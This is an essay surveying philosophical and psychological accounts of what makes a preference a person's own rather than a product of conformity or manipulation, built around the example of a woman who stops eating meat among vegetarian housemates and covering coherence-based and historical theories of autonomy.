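# Telling genuine preferences from conformity and manipulation

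## What it means for a preference to be one's own

People take many of their preferences from one another. Children grow up liking the food their parents cook, friends drift towards the same politics, and a person may claim to want something only because everybody else in the room does. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have all tried to say how a person's own preferences differ from those that come from going along with a group or being manipulated. Philosophers mostly discuss this as a question of autonomy, or self-government, which here means that a person's choices come from attitudes that are their own. Psychologists study conformity, a change in what someone says, does or prefers towards what others say, do or prefer. Economists model how crowds come to choose alike.

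### One statement, five histories

Mara ate meat most days before she moved into a shared house where nobody eats it. A year later, a visitor asks her about meat, and she says she prefers not to eat it. She could have come to that answer in at least five different ways over the year.

Perhaps Mara is pretending. She still likes bacon, buys it at a café near work, and tells the visitor otherwise because her housemates are listening and she wants them to like her. Psychologists call this compliance, which means conforming in public without changing in private. It is also preference falsification, because she states a preference she does not hold.

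Or she has changed her mind, reasoning that if five sensible housemates gave up meat, there is probably something to it. Conformity that also changes a private judgement or preference is called acceptance. The kind of influence on her is different too. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished normative influence, which works through the wish to meet other people's expectations and win their approval, from informational influence, which works because a person takes what others say or do as evidence. They wrote that the two usually occur together but can occur separately. Someone can go along with others by voicing a belief she rejects, and can take an opponent's word as evidence with no wish to agree with him.

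Her housemates may have got there the same way. Economists speak of herding when many people make the same choice because they observe one another's choices, though the word has several meanings in economics, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Their own narrower concept is the information cascade, in which each person does best to ignore private evidence and copy earlier choices. A house of six could give up meat because of one or two early hunches, with everyone else setting aside their own. Their shared diet would not prove a cascade, because people also converge when the group punishes deviants or when doing what the others do has direct benefits, such as the savings from cooking one pot of stew instead of two.

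Perhaps nobody's opinion influenced Mara. She cooked lentils because the kitchen had lentils, got good at it, and sometime around the spring began to dislike the smell of frying mince. She has come to like what she practises, which is also private acceptance. Textbooks commonly pair private acceptance with informational influence, and BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* presents it as the normal result of that influence. Mara doesn't fit this pairing well, because in this case she treated nobody's choice as evidence of anything. Some would call hers an adaptive preference, one that people form because the favoured option is available and the alternatives are not. That label fits only loosely, since the café gave her alternatives.

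Suppose instead that a housemate who wanted meat out of the kitchen told Mara that it was causing her headaches, knowing that it was not. This is manipulation, a wrongful or defective way of changing someone's mind. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they dispute what exactly makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among everyday manipulative tactics, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and ordinary conformity. A disapproving silence at dinner is normative influence, and it may also be manipulation if one housemate arranged it.

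Finally, Mara may have reasoned her way to her preference. She already thought it wrong to hurt animals without need, and she drew the conclusion after a year of good dinners showed her that she had no need. Her preference now coheres with the rest of her outlook. Coherence is the degree to which a person's preferences, values and beliefs fit and support one another. Decision theorists often ask for something weaker, such as transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers lentils to fish and fish to beef also prefer lentils to beef. All five Maras could meet that requirement, but this one differs from the others because her preference fits what she already cared about.

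### Why outside influence cannot be the fault

Freedom from outside influence seems too strict a test of whether a preference is one's own. All five Maras fail it, including the one who reasoned her way to her preference. One of her premises came from her housemates' cooking, and her concern for animals came from somewhere too, perhaps from a grandmother who kept hens.

Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that culture, family and friends are a precondition of autonomy, at least of the fuller kind in which a person runs her life by her values. A society offers its members a range of ways to live and things to value. Without that range, Copp argues, need would drive people's lives, and they might have no commitments that deserve to be called values, so they would have little to govern themselves by.

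The argument works well against the blanket standard, but it does not show that any particular influence is acceptable, since a person can need some upbringing and still have had a bad one. Copp holds that children do not choose their values autonomously and are no less capable of autonomy later, but allows that an adult who exercises no control over changes in her values might be less than fully autonomous. If a taste for lentils counts as a value at all, this may apply to the version of Mara who drifted into it, since she is an adult and exercised little control over the change.

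John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher usually remembered for championing individuality, also insisted that people should draw on what others have learned. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) called it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before one's own arrival, and treated other people's customs as "presumptive evidence" of what their experience had taught them. The Mara who trusts her housemates' example treats it in much the same way. Mill also gave three objections to simply following custom. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but the lesson may not suit her. Third, even if the custom is good and does suit her, following it merely because it is the custom gives her no practice in choosing. Mara could look into the first two by asking her housemates why they stopped and whether their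 reasons apply to her. The third would still apply if their answers satisfied her, because it concerns how she came to follow their example in the first place.

The question, then, is which influences count against a preference being one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy is an attempt to distinguish forces that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it but disagree about why. On structural accounts, the answer depends on how a preference fits the person's present attitudes, and on historical accounts, it depends on how the person acquired the preference. Requiring "independence" does not settle the dispute, because the word may have no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of independence self-rule requires, as John Christman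 suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003).

### Having it, owning it, and a claim on others

People often treat three questions about someone like Mara as one: whether she really has the preference, whether it is her own, and whether others should respect it. In easy cases all three have the same answer, which is probably why people don't separate them.

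A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, and it shows in choices, ratings or considered judgement. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference belongs to somebody and compares options, so "Mara prefers lentils to beef" is a different claim from "lentils are better than beef". The pretending Mara seems to lack the preference she reports. Yet some economists hold that preferences are just patterns of choice, and on that view she does prefer lentils, because she chooses them every night at home. Their opponents, who take preferences to be states of mind, would answer that she chooses lentils but wants bacon. Describing the options in full resolves part of this disagreement. Mara prefers lentils with her housemates' goodwill to bacon without it, and prefers bacon to lentils when nobody is around. She has both preferences,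 though neither is the one the visitor inferred at dinner.

The deceived Mara, by contrast, plainly has the preference, since she turns down a ham sandwich even at an airport where nobody knows her. It is hers in what Copp calls the trivial sense, that she is the person who has it. But it is unclear whether she governs herself when she acts on it. The term "genuine preference" concerns that question, and means a preference that counts as the agent's own under whichever account is being discussed.

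Suppose a woman avoids ham because of a lie, and the host of a party she attends knows this. The host should tell her, but it would still be wrong to slip ham into her soup on the ground that the preference is not really hers. Christman makes a more general point about paternalism, which is interfering with people against their will for their own good. Even when we know that outside pressures severely limit a person's ability to choose independently, overriding her can show her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes. Christman adds that the interference might still be justified, though something is lost. Others can therefore have reason to respect a preference that is not fully the person's own.

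In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a guest who admires an ornament and an owner who offers it as a gift. The owner grew up in a family that punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment, and she now sincerely prefers that other people have what they want. She says so, her other behaviour is consistent with it, and she endorses the preference on reflection. Pettigrew accepts that the preference is genuinely hers, but he thinks the guest still does some wrong by taking the ornament, though less than by taking it without asking.

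Pettigrew agrees that outside influence alone cannot explain this, since it shapes nearly all preferences, so the explanation must lie in how the influence works. In a contrasting case, Holt never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from society and a partner, then comes to value being a parent through long attention to the child. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective. The pressure pushed Holt into parenthood but left Holt room to decide what to make of it. The ornament's owner had no such room, because the owner was punished for the preference itself.

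Someone who shares Pettigrew's unease about the ornament could explain it more simply by denying that the owner's preference is her own. The cases do not rule that out, but they do show that "it is hers" and "it is enough to act on" are separate claims, which a person can accept or reject independently. The cases also bear on Mara's year of lentils, where it matters whether the house penalized her for liking meat or only put a lot of good lentils in front of her.

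### Consent, welfare and votes

Whether a preference is a person's own matters most obviously in practice when they give consent. Enoch argues in the *Philosophical Review* that consent matters because autonomy is valuable. On that view, consent carries less force when it rests on a preference that isn't the person's own. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

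Welfare raises a related difficulty. If a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants, someone trying to help Mara should stock her fridge with tofu, but a Mara who was only pretending would be worse off. Philosophers who tie welfare to preferences usually filter the preferences first, a step they call laundering. But if someone other than Mara decides which of her preferences count, this brings back paternalism.

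An election counts stated preferences regardless of where they came from. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that John Kerry's early primary victories over Howard Dean in 2004 led to his later ones. To the extent that later voters followed earlier ones, Kerry's vote total overstates how many people chose him independently. Manipulation is harder to adjust for. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do, but an honest campaign speech does that too. Objecting to a vote as manipulated therefore requires a way to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

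### What a good test would need

All five Maras give the visitor the same answer, so that answer can't be used to tell them apart. Asking again when her housemates are out would identify the one who is pretending, but it wouldn't distinguish the other four from one another.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman encountered a version of this problem in the 1950s. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls growing dissatisfied with the simple contrast between public conformity and private acceptance after studying religious converts and cases of "brainwashing". These people's underlying beliefs had changed, but the new beliefs were not fully integrated with their other values and still needed outside support. Kelman therefore added a third process, identification, between compliance and internalization. In compliance, a person goes along for reward or approval. In identification,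 she goes along to keep up a relationship that is part of how she sees herself, as Mara might if being one of the household had come to matter to her. In internalization, she adopts the behaviour because it fits her own values.

Each process should affect behaviour under different conditions. Compliant behaviour appears only when the person exerting the influence can observe it, behaviour based on identification appears when the person influenced has the relationship in mind, and internalized behaviour appears whenever the relevant values are at stake, although other considerations may still override them. How Mara acts at the airport, or a month after moving out, would therefore help show which process is at work.

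Knowing that a change in preference is private and lasting would not be enough to tell whether the preference is one's own. In Kelman's model, internalization comes from the influence of credible people, and a trusted liar is credible. The housemate who invented the cause of the headaches could produce a change as private and lasting as an honest doctor's advice would. Real preferences can also have several sources. Mara may have started by pretending, then come to like the food, and only later found the argument about animals. In that case, a good test should report proportions or degrees rather than choose a single source.

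A test should also not assume which preferences are good. Whether giving up meat is enlightened or a fad does not show whether the choice was Mara's own or the house's. Some philosophers do want conditions on a preference's content, and some serious cases support them. Christman mentions a patient who may be anorexic, whose aversion to eating itself seems to count against their competence to decide. But such conditions may reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular theory approves of. A plainer objection here is that the five Maras state the same preference, so a test that looks only at what she prefers must give the same verdict on all of them.

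Lastly, the test has to work for someone, such as a doctor, a pollster or a new friend, who meets Mara now and has no record of the year. Asking her is of limited help, because she may not know what happened either. The deceived Mara will sincerely say that she gave up meat because of her headaches. An outsider can examine only the present, above all how this preference fits with the rest of what she wants, values and believes.

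## The argument that coherence makes a preference one's own

A structural account concerns only Mara's present attitudes, so an outsider who knows nothing about her year could still apply it. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, suggests that accounts of this general kind attract philosophers because they seem to avoid controversial assumptions about values and don't invite paternalism.

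### Desires about desires

The best-known structural account began with a 1971 paper on free will by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who later applied the same idea to autonomy. People have first-order desires to do or have things, such as to eat bacon or sleep late. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the first-order desire that moves her to act. People also have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes. A second-order volition is a person's wish for a particular desire to move her to act. On this account, when her will matches that wish, she identifies with what moves her, and the desire is her own.

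Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, illustrates Frankfurt's account with two drug users. Jane has an urge to take drugs and also a desire not to. She wants to act on the second desire, but she gives in to the urge. Beatrice wants drugs, wants to act on that desire, and would bring it back if it faded. Both women take drugs, but on Frankfurt's account only Beatrice acts on a desire of her own.

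The Mara who reasoned her way out of eating meat wants her aversion to outweigh any temptation when she walks past the café, so it is hers. The same goes for the Mara who trusted her housemates' example, and for the deceived one, who would be alarmed to catch herself reaching for a sausage. The Mara who drifted into her preference dislikes the smell of frying mince but may never have had a view on whether that dislike should guide her. If she hasn't, nothing yet makes it hers. The Mara who is pretending has no aversion to meat. She acts at dinner from a wish to be liked, which is hers only if she is content to be someone who fibs for goodwill.

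But a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so it is unclear why it should make another desire Mara's own. Frankfurt conceded that people can form such desires capriciously, without serious thought. If a second-order volition needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the regress problem. If the series stops, the desire at the top has no endorsement, and everything Mara owns rests on a desire that, by the account's own standard, she doesn't own. This is the *ab initio* problem, a name that Pugh credits to John Christman.

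Gary Watson, who pressed the regress objection in 1975, thought Frankfurt's account failed because a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Watson's alternative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, was that a person's point of view consists of her judgements about which actions are most worth performing. Mara's judgement that she shouldn't hurt animals without need is more than an urge, because she can say what is good about acting on it. The deceived Mara passes again, since she judges that a day without a headache is worth a change of diet. The drifter's dislike of mince is only an appetite unless she also thinks there is some reason to act on it.

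Pugh accepts that values are a better candidate than bare desires for what is a person's own, but thinks the same question arises about values, because people can feel estranged from them too. Some patients with anorexia later regret refusing treatment and having held the values that led them to refuse. If a person can look back on her values as an intrusion, the fact that they were values doesn't show that they were her own.

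Frankfurt tried more than once to stop the regress. At first he held that it ends when a person makes a decisive commitment to one of her desires. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary if she has no reason to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered that a commitment is hardly arbitrary when she makes it without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. Later he dropped the requirement of a decision. Evanston's *Perpetual Openness* (2023) traces this change to a paper in which Frankfurt described satisfaction, a state of the whole mind in which a person has no tendency to want to change how she is. Since satisfaction is only the absence of that tendency, it doesn't need endorsing, and the regress ends. On this later view, a desire gets its authority from its place in an undivided mind, and its rank hardly matters.

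### Ekstrom's theory and Pugh's amendments

Ekstrom (1993), in *A coherence theory of autonomy*, developed this idea of a harmonious whole into a detailed theory. Pugh explains the special senses she gives some ordinary words. A "preference" is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act, formed in line with the person's own conception of the good. This is much like Frankfurt's second-order volition with one of Watson's evaluations built in. An "acceptance" is a belief formed in line with the person's own conception of the true. A person's character system consists of all the preferences and acceptances they have at a given time. Their self is that system together with the ability to reshape it, and their true self is the part that coheres.

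Ekstrom calls a preference authorized when it coheres with the character system, which can happen in two ways. Suppose Mara prefers to act on her aversion to meat, but she also wants the café's bacon. If siding with the aversion is more valuable for her, given everything else she prefers and accepts, she has defeated the rival desire. Some rivals are too strong to defeat. Mara may want to eat her grandmother's roast chicken on Sundays, because refusing it would hurt an old woman she loves. She might add a desire to spend Sunday mornings cooking with her grandmother. If avoiding meat and cooking together is at least as valuable, by her own standards, as eating the chicken, she has neutralized the rival, and her preference still coheres.

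"More valuable" could describe having a desire or the desire's object. Pugh imagines someone who will be tortured unless she has a certain desire. She has an excellent reason to have the desire but no reason to think its object is good. Pugh reads Ekstrom as counting only reasons to think the object is good. On that reading, the housemates' approval does nothing to authorize Mara's aversion to meat, because it rewards her for disliking bacon without giving her a reason to think bacon is worth avoiding.

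Ekstrom gave three reasons to think that the coherent part of Mara is the real Mara. Attitudes that support one another tend to last, the person can defend them when challenged, and she can act on them comfortably, without inner division. This seems true, but a prejudice can have all three features. Evanston objects that these reasons concern how well a person's attitudes fit together and leave out her part in adopting them.

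The coherence theory does better against the regress. David Velleman had argued that whatever plays the role of the agent can never itself be the object of critical reflection, since otherwise we could ask who was doing the reflecting. Pugh denies that anything needs to be exempt. Mara can ask whether her concern for animals is sentimental and answer from what she believes about pain, then question those beliefs in light of her other attitudes. Her attitudes support one another, so none of them has to come first. The weakness is that attitudes with almost any content can support one another in a circle.

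Pugh defends a modified version of the theory. One of his changes is to require that acceptances also be rational. Ekstrom judged them only by the person's own conception of the truth, which allows beliefs held in a plainly irrational way. Pugh describes a person with depression who wants to die because she believes that her life is worthless. She can give no cogent reason for the belief, and nothing changes her mind, including good evidence that other people care about her. Her wish to die may cohere perfectly with that belief, but Pugh thinks she lacks autonomy with respect to the wish. He adds that a rational belief may be false, and a delusion may happen to be true, because the requirement concerns how the person holds the belief.

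The other change makes the theory less demanding. Jim values a career in medicine but also wants more time with his family. He judges family time slightly more valuable, yet goes into medicine anyway. On Ekstrom's formula his choice isn't authorized, which seems harsh. Pugh requires only that Jim had sufficient reason for his choice, even if he thought he had slightly better reason to do something else.

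Neither change helps much with the deceived Mara. She reasonably believed a housemate she had no cause to distrust, and her aversion to meat follows sensibly from that belief. Pugh treats deception in a separate chapter on controlling influences, so he doesn't need coherence to identify every case. For the drifting Mara, the answer depends largely on whether she ever evaluated her habit. The theory requires her to have done so at some point, though not necessarily consciously. A half-noticed moment in front of the fridge in April might be enough, but she and the visitor may both be unable to say whether there was one.

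### Ann, Beth and a patient housemate

Alfred Mele devised a case that challenges all these accounts. Ann and Beth are talented young philosophers. Ann gives all her energy to philosophy, while Beth has hobbies. People who want more work out of Beth enlist neuroscientists, who brainwash her without her consent until she has the same hierarchy of values as Ann and the two are psychologically identical. Beth then gladly gives up her hobbies.

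Every attitude that supports Ann's devotion to philosophy now supports Beth's. A test based only on present attitudes must therefore pass both women or fail both, and few people would want to fail Ann. Mele concludes from the case that history matters, and holds that an attitude is a person's own only if she was not compelled to have it. Christman asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected properly on how she got it.

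Mara's housemate can get the same result without a laboratory, so the problem isn't confined to science fiction. His lie about headaches was easy to expose, because Mara could eat a burger, feel fine, and find that she had no reason left for her aversion. A more patient housemate would also give her beliefs and desires that support it. Over the winter, he leaves out a well-researched article on the intelligence of pigs. He remarks now and then, truthfully, that Mara has always been soft-hearted. He cooks superb meatless dinners and makes sure that his cousin, who farms pigs kindly and talks well about it, never comes to one. By summer, Mara believes that farmed pigs suffer, wants not to cause suffering, believes that she eats well without meat, and wants to be guided by her aversion to it. The Mara who reasoned honestly has the same attitudes with the same connections between them, and would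 give the visitor the same reasons.

Checking her beliefs against the facts wouldn't distinguish the two, because everything this housemate told her was true. He shaped her largely by withholding arguments, and examining the ones she heard wouldn't reveal what was missing. Coherence still has some value as evidence, because someone who plants a single attitude and does nothing more will often leave it in conflict with the person's other attitudes, and a careful interviewer might notice. A more skilled manipulator leaves fewer of these conflicts to find.

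Pugh offers a partial answer by comparing a person's character to the philosopher Otto Neurath's raft, which sailors must rebuild one plank at a time while afloat. On his view, new attitudes have to fit those already there, so a change compatible with autonomy will be gradual, and replacing everything at once would break the continuity of the person's identity. This explains what was wrong with Beth's change, but it doesn't help with Mara, whose housemate worked on her gradually. It may also be unfair to people who sincerely change their lives in a week. And a purely structural account can't use a rule about the speed of a change, because that rule depends on the person's past.

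Gough (2025) reports in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* that Pugh is willing to accept the awkward conclusion that a successfully brainwashed person like Beth is autonomous as long as her new character is coherent. In Pugh's view, the brainwashers deeply wronged Beth by changing her character against her will, but the resulting choices are hers.

Frankfurt accepted that conclusion. He held that the causes of our desires don't matter, only whether we identify with them. "We can be only what nature and life make us", he wrote in a passage that Evanston quotes. He thought freedom of the will required wholeheartedness, but didn't require a person to have originated or controlled what she wills. Ann didn't choose her starting character either. If her devotion to work came from ambitious parents and a placid temperament, Frankfurt's critics have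 to explain why those causes are better than the neuroscientists' intervention. The obvious answer is that the neuroscientists had a plan for Beth and bypassed her judgement to carry it out, but ambitious parents have plans too, so the critics need to explain which plans matter and why.

If Frankfurt is right, a preference can be both a person's own and the product of manipulation. That might satisfy a doctor deciding whether to respect a refusal of treatment, but it doesn't help Mara if she wants to know whether her housemate has been manipulating her.

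Ekstrom could reply in two other ways. She could say that Beth wakes up with no preferences in Ekstrom's sense, only copies of Ann's conclusions, because such a preference requires an evaluation that actually took place. That seems right for the morning, but by lunchtime Beth will have thought about philosophy and her abandoned hobbies, and she will side with philosophy because she must evaluate them with the values she now has. Ekstrom could also appeal to the ability to reshape one's character, which she includes in the self. Beth would fail the test if the procedure had removed that ability, but Ann has it, so Beth, as her duplicate, has it too. Mara's housemate likewise left Mara able to change her mind but arranged for her to have no occasion to.

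### When one desire reshapes the rest

Gough argues that coherence can be misleading even when nobody has planted the preference. The argument starts from the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales. Under the Act, doctors must generally respect a patient's decision, however unwise it seems, if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it and communicate her decision. Gough is concerned with patients who appear to pass all four parts of this test yet seem unable to decide for themselves.

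The main examples are certain cases of anorexia nervosa, which Gough thinks are common enough to matter, though not typical of the illness. In these cases, the person decided to lose weight before she was ill, on reflection and without compulsion. She still wants to lose weight, and she wants to keep wanting it. Doctors have explained her condition, and she has had to think at length about her desire and its history, but she still endorses it. Because her second-order desires support it and it fits her other attitudes, Frankfurt, Ekstrom and Pugh would all have to count it as hers. It also seems to pass Mele's and Christman's historical tests.

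According to Gough, the problem is that the desire produced the harmony. As it grew, it came to organize the rest of her thinking, and any belief or desire that clashed with it gave way. In extreme cases, patients faced with a conflict between losing weight and staying alive gave up the wish to live and said they did not "mind dying". Gough calls this tyrannical coherence. By the end, there is no conflict left for a coherence test to detect. Shortly before that, while some wish to live remains, the test gives the perverse result that the wish to live is the attitude that doesn't fit.

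Gough distinguishes three features such a state can have. It may be fixed, meaning that it hardly responds to considerations against it. It may have direct motivational force, so that resisting it is an exhausting struggle. And it may have inner influence, the power to change the person's other attitudes. Gough, a former smoker, illustrates inner influence with quitting. Cravings are unpleasant, but they are alienating because they come with arguments in what sounds like one's own voice, such as that one cigarette won't hurt or that a shorter life with smoking would be better anyway. Fixity alone is harmless, as when Gough expects always to want to smoke but finds that the desire no longer has any force and is easy to set aside. Fixity combined with either of the other features undermines autonomy. A sudden urge that isn't fixed can also undermine autonomy if it produces an action before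 the person can reject it.

These observations lead to a condition that Gough calls non-tyranny. A person is autonomous with respect to a decision only if she can resist the influence of any given affective state on it. Affective states here include moods, emotions, motives and values. She might resist by changing the state or by keeping it from affecting what she does, but she doesn't have to be willing to resist. Gough, for example, is a vegan who refuses to eat meat and expects never to do so. But Gough could eat it, and would feel differently about doing so after a conclusive argument that animals don't suffer. Most versions of Mara are in the same position. The visitor could check by asking what would change her mind and seeing whether her concern for animals responds to good arguments or whether she adjusts every other belief to protect it.

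Gough says that Beth still passes the coherence test when it requires non-tyranny, because her new values interact as harmoniously as Ann's do. Gough contrasts Beth, whom the neuroscientists interfered with in the past, with the patient, whose inner life has something wrong with it at present. The Mara whose housemate is patient would also pass, since she could eat a sausage tomorrow if she saw reason to.

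Pugh, who considers a similar case of anorexia, leans towards saying that the patient's refusal of treatment should carry legal weight. Gough assumes from the start that this can't be right if there is a principled way to avoid it, so the argument for the condition has less force for someone who shares Pugh's inclination. Pugh's alternative is to say that the patient overvalues thinness. As Gough points out, that means judging her values, which a purely structural or procedural account was supposed to avoid.

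Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has written about addiction and personality disorder, doubts that such people have lost the ability to resist. Some of them choose money over drugs, and many change when they acquire new responsibilities or when others hold them to account. She concludes that they had the control all along and needed a strong enough reason to use it. Gough thinks it is more natural to say that they gained it. Gough's father smoked from the age of twelve and wanted to quit for years, but managed to only when he had children. Both descriptions fit his story, and it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them. This makes the condition hard to apply, because an assessor has to tell "can't" from "won't" in a patient who may have reasons to mislead. The reasoning would also be circular if the assessor treated the refusal of food as proof that the patient couldn't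 have chosen otherwise. Gough admits the difficulty but replies that the existing legal tests are also hard to apply and invite the same circular reasoning. Psychological measures of how well people regulate their emotions could supply indirect evidence.

The most troubling objection is that a parent who sees her child in danger can't help moving to save it, so by Gough's condition she doesn't act autonomously. Gough accepts this, and says much the same about the will to live when someone betrays a friend at gunpoint. Autonomy is only one ingredient of a good life, and people may do well to give some of it up for those they love. This is defensible as a claim about autonomy, but it is hard to believe as an account of which preferences are a person's own, because a mother's wish to save her child seems as much hers as anything could be. Strict coherentists hold instead that a person can act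 autonomously on a desire so central to her identity that she could not even will to resist it. That view fits the mother well but the patient badly. Neither theory gives a satisfying way to tell whether being unable to resist a desire is a sign of commitment or of captivity.

The non-tyranny condition also gives no rule for counting affective states. It forbids any single state from being irresistible, but Gough allows that a person's affective states together may govern everything she does. Suppose a patient's desire to be thin comes with a love of self-control and a disgust at feeling full, and she could resist any one of them but not all three at once. She violates the condition if we count these as one state, but not if we count them as three.

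### Whether a divided person can own a preference

The cases so far suggest that coherence isn't enough, and it may not be necessary either. Ekstrom (2005), in *Autonomy and Personal Integration*, observes that Frankfurt and Watson both assume that an action is less autonomous when it comes from an attitude that conflicts with other parts of the person's mind. They differ on which conflicts matter. In Frankfurt's later work, a wholehearted person may still have an unwelcome urge, but she must have rejected it "as an outlaw". Paul Hughes goes further, arguing that a person who acts while torn between two desires isn't autonomous at all, because no single self is directing her.

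This seems too strict. Pugh answers that when neither option is better, a person can just pick one, and that picking helps settle what she wants. Her choice is autonomous as long as she had sufficient reason for it. He notes that doctors don't readily treat a dying patient's ambivalence about a hard decision as a sign of incompetence, and it would be alarming if they did.

Pugh's patient ends up on one side, but other philosophers question whether people should always try to. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is unavoidable in many decisions, especially for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions, and Marina Oshana makes a similar point about living in a racist society. For someone in that position, becoming wholehearted could mean disowning part of her background. Logi Gunnarsson, in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, defends the stronger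 claim that being true to oneself sometimes requires ambivalence. Mara might be a mild example. She thinks it wrong to kill hens, but she also thinks that eating her grandmother's chicken soup at New Year is part of belonging to her family. If she eats lentils all year and the soup in January, with some discomfort, both preferences seem to be hers.

A coherence theorist could say that Mara has a single, more complicated preference, which is to eat no meat except at New Year. Sometimes that will be true, but if she means it as a policy, she should no longer feel much discomfort. Redescribing people's preferences this way whenever they are torn would protect the theory, but it would also make coherence too easy to achieve.

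Conflict can also be useful. Evanston imagines a woman who grew up being taught that women find fulfilment in the home and who is happy there. Her beliefs, desires and experience support one another, so she has little reason to ask whether she would have chosen this life. A stray ambition or an unexplained resentment might make her uneasy enough to start asking.

The same may be true of Mara. Suppose her patient housemate failed to remove one desire, and she still slows down outside the café when she smells bacon. Under a coherence test, this desire is not part of her true self because her other attitudes outweigh it. But her housemate encouraged most of those attitudes, and she liked bacon before he began. If she had reached them through honest reasoning instead, she might still slow down outside the café, but the smell would be an ordinary temptation that she has good reason to ignore.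 To tell the two cases apart, the visitor would have to learn which of her attitudes came first and what changed the others.

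## The argument that history decides

Two people can have the same attitudes today but have acquired them in very different ways. Defenders of historical accounts think that whether a preference is genuine depends on how the person acquired it. They agree that nearly all preferences come partly from outside, so each needs a condition that separates the histories that spoil a preference from those that don't. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that structural accounts can't escape the problem of planted coherence by requiring coherence over a whole lifetime. If a person's manipulators have conditioned her severely enough, she will keep building her life around their instructions.

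### Sour grapes

In an old fable that La Fontaine retold, a fox wants some grapes but can't reach them, so he decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference. Elster was worried about utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if others keep the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them, so his indifference is a poor reason to deny him the grapes.

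Costella (2023) gives an exact definition of adaptive preferences in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes every medical school. His preference is adaptive if losing his favourite option leads him to rank the best remaining option strictly above it. He has to come to prefer farming to medicine, so taking up farming only because nothing better remains doesn't meet the definition.

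Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, is equally strict about a teenager who dreams of composing, learns that she lacks the talent, and becomes a philosopher. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, her preference for philosophy over law hasn't changed. She has an adaptive preference only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could compose. Enoch also excludes people who have only learned what an option would involve. A fox who finds that he could reach the grapes only by risking a broken leg can sensibly walk away and still think them sweet. This makes real cases hard to classify. A woman who becomes a man's third wife in a polygamous Mormon community may have adapted, or she may prefer the marriage only to staying single there or to facing the consequences of leaving. If the marriage is simply the best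 of her bad options, Enoch argues, taking it away and changing nothing else would add insult to injury.

By these standards, the Mara who drifted into disliking mince is a doubtful case of adaptation. She could have bought bacon at the café, and Enoch distinguishes adaptation from ordinary changes in taste over time, such as his own loss of interest in quinoa salad. Her change after a year of cooking lentils looks more like his than like sour grapes. A clearer case would be a Mara who loved bacon, heard that nobody in town would ever sell it again, and within a week came to believe it had always been too salty.

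Elster thought that adaptation undermines autonomy but that deliberate character planning can support it. In character planning, a person sees the limits on her options and tries to change her wants to suit them. If Mara had moved in knowing there would be no bacon, and had bought a chickpea cookbook so that she would mind less, she would have been planning her character. She and the fox would both end up wanting what they can have, so Elster has to explain why only the fox's autonomy is undermined.

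Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work of how adaptation differs from character planning, and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation happens without a person's awareness, but so does getting hungry, which doesn't undermine autonomy. The third is that adaptation comes from drives, while character planning comes from preferences about one's own preferences. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants to have only obedient desires and so suppresses, without noticing, her reluctance to wash the dishes. On the third explanation she is planning her character, even if she came to value obedience because a chauvinistic society gave her few alternatives.

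### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster treated autonomy as whatever remains after we discard the desires that suspect mechanisms have shaped. Colburn objects that we can't tell which mechanisms are suspect until we know what autonomy is. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse the value if she reflects on it, though she need never do so, and her reflection must be independent. A covert influence destroys that independence. Colburn calls an influence covert when it explains a person's commitment but could no longer do so if she knew about it.

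He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream during a film. At the interval people want ice-cream and suppose they want it because it is delicious. If someone told them about the frames, some would still want it, but they could no longer explain the desire that way. Either they would have some other reason for wanting ice-cream, or the desire would have become a craving they would like to be rid of. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The woman with the chickpea cookbook, however, can announce at dinner that she is learning to like chickpeas because there is no bacon, and her plan works as well as before.

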